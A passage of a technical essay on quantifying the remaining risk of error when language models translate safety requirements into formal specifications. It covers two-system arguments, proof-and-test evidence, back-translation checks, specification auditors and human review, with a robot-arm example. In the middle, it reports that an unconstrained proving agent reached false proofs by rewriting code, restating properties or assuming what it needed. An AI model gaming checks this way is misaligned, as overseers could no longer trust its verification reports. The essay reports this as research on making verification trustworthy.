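A plant can avoid some of this by having the formula and the tests written before the code, in separate sessions. The code then can't influence either one, but if the model misreads the sentence the same way every time, the formula and the tests will still share that error. To catch it, the expected results have to come from somebody who didn't get them from the model, such as an engineer who marks sample runs as acceptable or not.

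### When failure and imperfection can be multiplied

Multiplying is justified in one arrangement even though some situations are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby developed it from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is simple and hard-wired, so it might have no faults.

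Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does.
4. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand.

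Therefore

P(pair fails) ≤ pA × pB

The fourth step would be wrong for two ordinary systems, because if B *fails* on a demand, the demand is probably hard and A is more likely to fail as well. But B's *imperfection* is a fact about B as a whole, so it provides no information about whether a particular demand is easy or hard. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000.

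In practice, assessors don't know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails during testing, they may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose they think it equally likely that the requirements are clear, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001, or confusing, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.019. Then pA and pB still average 0.001 and 0.01, but their product averages 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the product of the averages.

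Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can come only from something the two systems have in common, such as a shared mechanism or interpretation of the requirements. They include all of that in C, their term for the risk of wrong requirements, and assume that a fault of this kind makes the pair fail on every demand. The total is then at most about

C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, on the grounds that the two systems share only a few critical safety requirements, which the safety case examines at length.

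That value isn't credible if a language model interpreted the requirement for both systems. If the model has a 1% chance of misreading the requirement and both systems follow its reading, C is 1%. The pair's total is then about 1.001%, a thousand times the product, and improving either system would hardly change it.

### When a proof and tests share a doubt

Engineers often support one claim with two kinds of evidence, or *legs*, such as a proof and a test campaign. Littlewood and Wright modelled this with a Bayesian network of six variables in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007).

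| Variable | Meaning | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | whether the specification is correct | nothing else in the network |
| O | whether the test oracle is correct | Z |
| S | the system's probability of failure on a demand | Z |
| V | whether the proof succeeds | S and Z |
| T | whether the tests show any failures | S and O |
| C | whether the assessor accepts the claim (not the C above) | V and T |

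The calculation rests on two cautious assumptions: any system passes a proof against a wrong specification, and any system passes its tests if the oracle is wrong. The link between the specification (Z) and the oracle (O) is therefore crucial, because if both are wrong, neither the proof nor the tests can reveal a bad system.

In one of the paper's examples, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the proof succeeds and the system passes 4,602 tests. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The remaining doubt about that claim is 0.022% if the test oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong. The doubt therefore differs by a factor of more than 400 on the same evidence. A plant that generates its tests from the translated formula is close to the second case.

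In their most encouraging example, a proof alone and tests alone each leave a doubt of 12%, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on an unusual belief that the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when the specification is right. If we reverse the direction of that link and keep everything else the same, their formula gives about 9%, so combining the proof and the tests removes much less of the doubt.

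Adding a successful proof can even lower confidence. In another example, the assessor starts with 80.0% confidence in the claim.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The proof and the tests each raise confidence on their own, but adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. The assessor in this example gives the system less than a 1% chance of being perfect. Checking it against a correct specification would almost certainly have exposed its faults, so a successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. The tests can't remove this doubt, because the assessor also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too.

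Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold beliefs like these and take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. The effect also depends on the claim, since in their model tests without a failure can never lower confidence that the system is perfect. Still, a plant that adds a proof to its tests can't assume that confidence will rise.

### The robot arm under each rule

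We can now calculate a figure for the arm, using the 1% chance of error we have assumed throughout for the formula and invented chances for the other sources of error.

| Link | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Formula | 1% |
| Meaning of `enter`, `stop` and `reset` | 0.5% |
| System model | 2% |
| Proof checker | 0.1% |
| Compiler and hardware | 0.4% |

If all the links are right, the arm does what the engineers intended. The next table gives the chance that at least one link is wrong, first for the arm's formula alone and then for a guarantee that needs all 40 of the plant's formulas. For simplicity, the 40 formulas share the other four links.

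| What the guarantee needs | Largest error | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's formula and the other links | 2% | 3.9% | 4% |
| All 40 formulas and the other links | 2% | 35% | 43% |

For the arm alone, the manager should use 4%. Adding doesn't require the errors to be independent, and here it gives a figure only a twentieth of a percentage point higher than multiplying does. The 2% would be right only if every other error occurred together with an error in the system model, and there is no reason to expect a misread sentence to coincide with a badly modelled brake. For all 40 formulas, the choice between 35% and 43% matters more, but neither figure would justify relying on the guarantee without further checks.

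Suppose the plant adds a pressure mat inside the cell, with its own software, which also stops the arm and keeps it stopped until reset. The mat is system A, and it fails on 1 entry in 1,000. The verified controller is system B, and it has at most a 4% chance of being imperfect. If the mat's failures are independent of any imperfection in the controller, the probability that a person who enters is unprotected is at most 0.001 × 0.04, or 1 in 25,000.

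If the same model interpreted the sentence for both, the 1% chance of a misreading moves into C, and the controller's other links still add up to 3%:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.03 ≈ 1.003%

That is about 1 entry in 100. The figure is cautious because a shared misreading is assumed to defeat both systems every time. A mat that failed ten times less often would lower it only to 1.0003%. But if an engineer who has never seen the model's formula writes the mat's requirement, and only one misreading in ten appears in both, C falls to 0.1% and the total to about 0.104%.

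## What a successful proof and a passed check say about the specification

After the translator writes the arm's formula, the model checker finds a proof or fails to, another model compares the formula with the original sentence, and an engineer reads the formula. Each result should change the estimated chance that the formula is wrong, but a good result doesn't always lower it.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that the formula is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. A 5% chance of a mistranslation is odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' theorem,

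odds after = odds before × P(result given wrong) / P(result given right)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that the result gives no evidence about the formula, and a ratio above 1 means that the result makes a mistranslation more likely.

### Why a proof can count against the formula

A formula that is too weak holds for every controller that satisfies the correct formula and for some that don't. A proof attempt is therefore usually more likely to succeed with the weak formula.

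Suppose the arm's formula has a 5% chance of being too weak and is otherwise right. Suppose also that proofs succeed for 90% of too-weak formulas and 30% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 1,000 such formulas, 50 are too weak and 45 of those get a proof, while 950 are right and 285 of those get a proof. Of the 330 formulas with a proof, 45 are too weak, so a successful proof raises the chance of a mistranslation from 5% to about 14%.

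The size of the effect depends on the 30%, which reflects everything that can stop a proof of a correct formula, such as a faulty controller or a solver that runs out of time. If the plant's programmers are so good that 85% of correct formulas get a proof, a proof raises the chance of a mistranslation only from 5% to 5.3%. A proof is suspicious when nobody expected it to succeed. When a coding agent's first draft of a difficult controller passes immediately, the engineers should look at the formula again. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a proof lowered confidence for the same reason, because their assessor gave the system almost no chance of being perfect.

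The proof is still evidence that the arm is safe. Suppose one controller in three is safe, the checker proves 90% of true statements, and every controller satisfies the weak formula. These assumptions produce the 90% and 30% above. Of the 330 proofs, 300 are for safe controllers. The proof therefore raises confidence that the arm is safe from 33% to 91%, even though it also raises the chance of a mistranslation. The remaining 9% chance that the arm is unsafe comes entirely from mistranslation.

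Formulas can also be too strong, and a successful proof is evidence against that mistake. In the next table, 3% of formulas are too weak, 2% are too strong, and proofs succeed for 5% of the too-strong ones.

| The formula is | Before | After a proof | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 95% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| too weak | 3% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| too strong | 2% | 0.3% | 2.8% |

A failed attempt makes it slightly more likely that the formula is right, because most failures in this example come from bad controllers and slow solvers. Lahiri warns against concluding much from a failure alone, because it is evidence about the search for a proof, not about the program.

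A counterexample is far more useful, because it can show a person that the specification itself is wrong. In Lahiri's tests on small Python programs, the system issued 53 proofs that a program violated its stated property. Six of these proofs concerned correct programs, yet all six showed real violations of the property as written, on inputs that the documentation had not excluded. For example, one program returns 2ⁿ modulo p, and the violation used p = −1 because nobody had written down that p must be positive.

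### When a proof carries no information

Lahiri's unconstrained agent proved buggy programs as often as correct ones, so its proofs have a likelihood ratio of 1. Lahiri found that the agent had rewritten the code in 57% of the false proofs, restated the property with helper functions it invented in 35%, and assumed something it needed in 8%.

In Lahiri's staged system, the agent must commit to its model of the Python library and its assumptions about the inputs before it sees the property. The system proved 72 of the 103 correct programs and 5 of the 103 buggy ones, so a proof was about 14 times as likely for a correct program as for a buggy one. The stages alone don't guarantee such a high ratio, since with GPT-5-mini, a weaker language model, the system proved 56 correct programs and 38 buggy ones, a ratio of 1.5. In one of the stronger model's five false proofs, the buggy program returned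 the maximum of a list plus 1. The model had copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, into its definition of "maximum", so the buggy program satisfied the property.

These ratios measure evidence about programs, not about translated formulas. For formulas, Singh and colleagues prove that when a right one and a wrong one get the same verdict from a solver, any score that depends only on the verdict can't do better than chance at telling them apart, because it gives both the same value.

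An engineer can also test the formula by running the checker on a deliberately faulty controller, such as one that pauses for one step when a person enters and then restarts. If the checker proves that this controller satisfies the formula, the formula is certainly too weak. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) use this test on a large scale in *SWE-PROOF*. They built formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from Python projects and required the verifier to reject the original buggy code in every case. They also made 25,457 small changes to correct implementations, and the verifier rejected 99.2% of the altered versions.

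### Translating back without seeing the requirement

When a language model is asked whether a formal text matches a requirement, reading "remove the front element" in the requirement can bias it toward interpreting the formal text the same way. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, try to avoid this bias with blind back-translation, the method behind one of Wang and colleagues' two scores. One model translates the formal text back into ordinary language without seeing the requirement. A second model then compares that back-translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal text.

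One specification in the tests is for a program that should remove the first element of an array, but it requires the result to equal the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last. The blind back-translation described an array with its last element missing, and the second model flagged the conflict.

To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, each labelled as matching or not. In 362 pairs, the formal text is a Dafny contract. In the rest, it is a statement of a competition mathematics problem in Lean (1,296 pairs), Isabelle (920) or Rocq (656). The researchers created most of the mismatches by altering one side of a matching pair so that it no longer matched the other.

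A checker could do well on such a collection by detecting which texts had been edited. The collection therefore includes 1,029 pairs in which the formal text was reworded without changing its meaning, for example by adding a clause that is always true. A checker that reacts to edits will wrongly reject these pairs.

All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass verification. In 62 of them, the error is in the English and the contract is the unchanged original, so the original contracts pass too. In this collection, a successful proof therefore doesn't help distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones.

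Each score below is the average of two percentages, the share of good pairs that the method passes and the share of bad pairs that it catches. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the comparisons.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
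| Back-translation, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Showing the judge more information made it worse, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. When the back-translating model could read the requirement, the average fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of bad pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Missing more bad pairs is the error one would expect if the model was repeating the requirement instead of describing the formal text. Amster and colleagues also removed some of the harmless rewrites from the judge's list, in case it was serving as an answer key, but the scores changed by less than a point.

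The advantage may not last as models improve. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it read both texts in a single pass. When its prompt included the list, adding a back-translation changed its score by less than a point in every language, though Amster and colleagues tested this judge only when it could also see the formal text.

### From recall to a discount

Let p be the chance that a formula is wrong before the check, r the share of wrong formulas that the check catches, and s the share of right formulas that it passes. Then

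P(wrong given passed) = p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × s]

On Dafny, the blind method caught 94.5% of the bad pairs and passed 91.7% of the good ones. With a 10% chance of a mistranslation to begin with, the chance after a pass is

0.1 × 0.055 / (0.1 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.917) ≈ 0.7%

Passing the check divides the odds of a mistranslation by about 17, but by only 7.5 on Lean. There, the check caught 88.4% of the bad pairs, and its average of 87.9% across bad and good pairs implies that it passed 87.4% of the good ones. A 10% chance of mistranslation then falls to about 1.5%.

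| Check | Bad pairs caught | Good pairs passed | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, blind back-translation | 94.5% | 91.7% | 0.7% | 56% |
| Dafny, one model with the list | 92.3% | 85.6% | 1.0% | 42% |
| Lean, blind back-translation | 88.4% | 87.4% | 1.5% | 44% |
| Lean, one model with the list | 95.9% | 70.5% | 0.6% | 27% |

The two Lean rows show that an average score is a bad guide here. The blind method has the higher average, but a pass from the cruder check leaves less than half as much doubt, because the cruder check misses fewer bad pairs. However, it also wrongly rejects almost 30% of the good pairs. A plant with three hundred formulas and plenty of engineers might still prefer it, but one with thousands of formulas would have too many false alarms to handle.

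A rejection doesn't prove that a formula is wrong either. Only a little over half of the formulas that the blind method would reject on Dafny would be wrong.

The Dafny miss rate is based on 10 missed pairs out of 182, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The remaining chance of error could therefore be as low as 0.4% or as high as 1.2%, even if the plant's mistakes were exactly like the ones in the collection.

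### Planted mistakes and natural ones

The bad pairs in the collection probably aren't representative of the mistakes translators make. In the Isabelle and Rocq parts, 92% and 83% of them were made by negating the whole statement, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. A translator given "the arm stops" is unlikely to write that the arm never stops, and much more likely to write `F stop`, which means that the arm eventually stops.

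Natural mistakes also differ from random edits because they reflect a model's biases. A model that writes "until" for "weak until" is biased toward that reading, and a similar model may have the same bias when it translates the formula back. Back-translation also can't reveal a condition that nobody wrote down. Every pair in the collection is short enough to take in at a glance, unlike many industrial specifications.

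Other results with back-translation are much less encouraging. Singh and colleagues tested a version of it on 488 formulas, of which 184 differed in meaning from the reference despite getting the same solver verdict. A right formula scored better than a wrong one only 57.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Amster and colleagues cite *Mathesis* (2025), which compared the two approaches on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Back-translation scored 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while a model that saw both texts scored 0.85. Amster and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and differences in models and prompts could account for much of it.

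Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found one way such a check can fail. They had models describe cloud access policies in English and then rebuild each policy from its description. Among the reasoning models, descriptions of the original and rebuilt policies were 91% to 96% similar on average. Depending on the model, 36% to 94% of the rebuilt policies had the same meaning as the original. The similarity measure is crude and a careful judge would do better, but the results show that two descriptions can match when the policies differ in meaning.

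All of this mainly affects r, and the doubt left after a pass is roughly proportional to 1 − r. If the check catches 60% of natural mistakes instead of 94.5%, the 10% chance of a mistranslation falls to 4.6% rather than 0.7%. A plant using the formula should measure r on mistakes its own translator has made, including some that made the specification too weak. Fifty such mistakes would give a better estimate of r than another thousand planted ones.

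Running a second check of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the mistakes left after the first check are the ones that are hard for such checks to catch. If the second check catches only half of those mistakes and passes 98% of the remaining correct formulas, a second pass lowers the chance of error from 0.7% to about 0.3%. If the two checks missed mistakes independently, a pass from both would lower it from the original 10% to 0.04% on the Dafny figures. Repeating the same check with the same settings may add nothing.

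### Auditors that can run the verifier

Ma and colleagues studied mistakes that a model makes naturally. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 bug reports and the code, and asked it to write a specification together with an implementation that the verifier accepts. Three language models then tried to refute each specification. They could submit their own implementations to the verifier and test claims about existing functions by running those functions. A specification passed if a majority accepted it on all five properties below.

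| Property | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| It covers all the behavior that the bug report requires | 42.5% |
| The intended behavior satisfies it | 13.1% |
| No buggy implementation satisfies it | 3.9% |
| It excludes no legitimate input | 3.1% |
| Its assumptions about existing functions are true | 1.9% |

On average across three verification languages, 56% of the specifications passed. The other 44% failed even though each was supposed to come with an implementation that had passed verification. Most of the failures were omissions: the specifications were usually accurate about the functions they described but left out others that the repair also needed. The plant's specification would have the same flaw if it covered when the arm's motor must stop but left out the gripper. A test with known bad controllers won't find that gap unless one of them misuses the gripper.

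To test how reliable the auditors are, Ma and colleagues took 2,000 specifications from a setting in which the model also had to write a patch for the bug. They couldn't use their finished benchmark because they had already repaired whatever the auditors flagged. A stronger model audited the 2,000 specifications without access to the earlier verdicts, the patches or the test results, and rejected 63.6%.

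The three votes on each specification agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.871 on the overall verdict and 0.861 on coverage (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The verdicts also predicted whether the patch would pass hidden tests, a result the auditors never saw. The auditors rejected 94.9% of the specifications when the patch failed and 58.1% when it passed. The odds of rejection were 13.5 times as high for the failed patches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 23.

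Both results are reassuring, but neither measures how often the specifications are wrong. One model can make the same misreading in all three votes. The hidden tests check the patch rather than the specification, and they are incomplete, since a separate search found faults in more than a quarter of the patches that had passed. Difficult bugs could also lead to both bad specifications and bad patches. Ma and colleagues reply that the auditors rejected over half of the specifications even when the patch worked, so the auditors weren't merely tracking whether the patch succeeded. This doesn't rule out difficulty as a common cause, because a patch for a difficult bug can still work by luck.

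We can't say how much passing an audit should lower the chance that a specification is wrong unless we know how often the auditors catch bad specifications and how often they pass good ones. Suppose they catch 90% of bad specifications and pass 80% of good ones. A rejection rate of 63.6% then means that 62% of all the specifications were bad, as are 17% of those that passed. If they instead catch 95% and pass 60%, the same rejection rate means that 43% of all the specifications were bad, as are 6% of those that passed. Labelling a few hundred specifications by hand would show which pair of rates is closer to the auditors' actual rates.

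### How well people read specifications

Many plants would have an engineer read the formula and sign it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this. Sixty-two participants, some with a background in formal methods, looked at positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each paired with a specification in signal temporal logic. They judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win and, if not, whether this was because no plan could satisfy it or because a plan that satisfied it could still lose.

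They got 45% right on average, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Their mistakes tended to be dangerous ones, since they were usually right when the specification was good but usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, without checking what else the specification permits. Somebody reading `F stop` this way would picture an arm that stops and stays stopped, and approve the specification.

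The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored higher on average, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The plant would therefore learn little from their signatures about which formulas to recheck.

Greenman and colleagues found better results on an easier task, translating short formulas into English. Their two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong, and researchers got 15% wrong. But a reviewer has to work out what a formula fails to forbid, which is a different task from explaining it.

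Suppose a reader approves 80% of correct formulas and 60% of too-weak ones, rates that seem reasonable given what Siu and colleagues observed. An approval then lowers the chance that a formula is too weak from 10% to 7.7%, which hardly justifies an hour of the engineer's time.

Better presentation can change this a great deal. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 people, mostly graduate students and software engineers, to review cloud access policies. Participants did each task first from the raw text and then again with a short summary of what the policy allows. To produce the summary, software computes an exact description of the allowed requests, and a language model shortens it. If the short version differs too much from the exact one, the software shows the exact one.

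| Task | Right with the raw policy | Right with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Name something allowed outside the intended area | 71% | 85% |
| List what a change newly allowed | 44% | 95% |
| List what a change no longer allowed | 39% | 93% |

In the two hardest tasks, the change had only rearranged the text, so the right answer was "nothing". Everyone saw the raw policy before the summary, so practice could have improved their answers. To allow for this, Vatsa and colleagues assumed that the whole gain on the second task came from practice. Practice alone would then have raised accuracy on the last task to about 70%, well below the observed 93%. The correction assumes that people learn equally fast on every task, but practice could explain the result only if the correction greatly underestimated its effect.

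Siu and colleagues had also tried an English version and a decision tree, and neither improved accuracy significantly. Their English version replaced each symbol with words, so readers still had to work out the consequences, which the policy summaries stated directly. For the arm, `F stop` translates to "if someone enters, then eventually the arm is stopped", and a tired engineer might approve that. Nobody at the plant would approve it if the specification spelled out the consequence that the arm may restart while the person is still inside, without a reset.

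### How far each kind of evidence moves the odds

The table ranks these results by how much they lower the chance of a mistranslation, from most to least. Several factors rest on assumed rates, so the order is more reliable than the numbers.

| Result | Odds that the formula is wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blind back-translation matches (Dafny) | divided by 17 | planted mistakes |
| Blind back-translation matches (Lean) | divided by 7.5 | planted mistakes |
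| The checker rejects a set of known bad controllers | divided by 5 | assumes that the set would expose 80% of wrong formulas |
| Blind back-translation matches, with natural mistakes | divided by 2.3 | assumes that it catches 60% of them |
| A second, similar check also passes | divided by 2 | assumes that it catches half of what the first missed |
| A person reads the formula and approves it | divided by 1.3 | assumed rates, in line with Siu and colleagues |
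| The proof succeeds | multiplied by 1 to 3 | depends on how surprising the proof is |

The table omits the audit by Ma and colleagues because nobody has measured its error rates. It also omits the policy summaries because the study of them didn't measure how often reviewers approve good and bad policies.

Evidence against a formula can be much stronger than anything in the table. A single dangerous controller that satisfies the formula, or a single acceptable run that violates it, shows that the formula is wrong. An engineer with spare time should therefore invent bad controllers and see whether the checker rejects them, starting with one that pauses the arm for one step and then moves it again.
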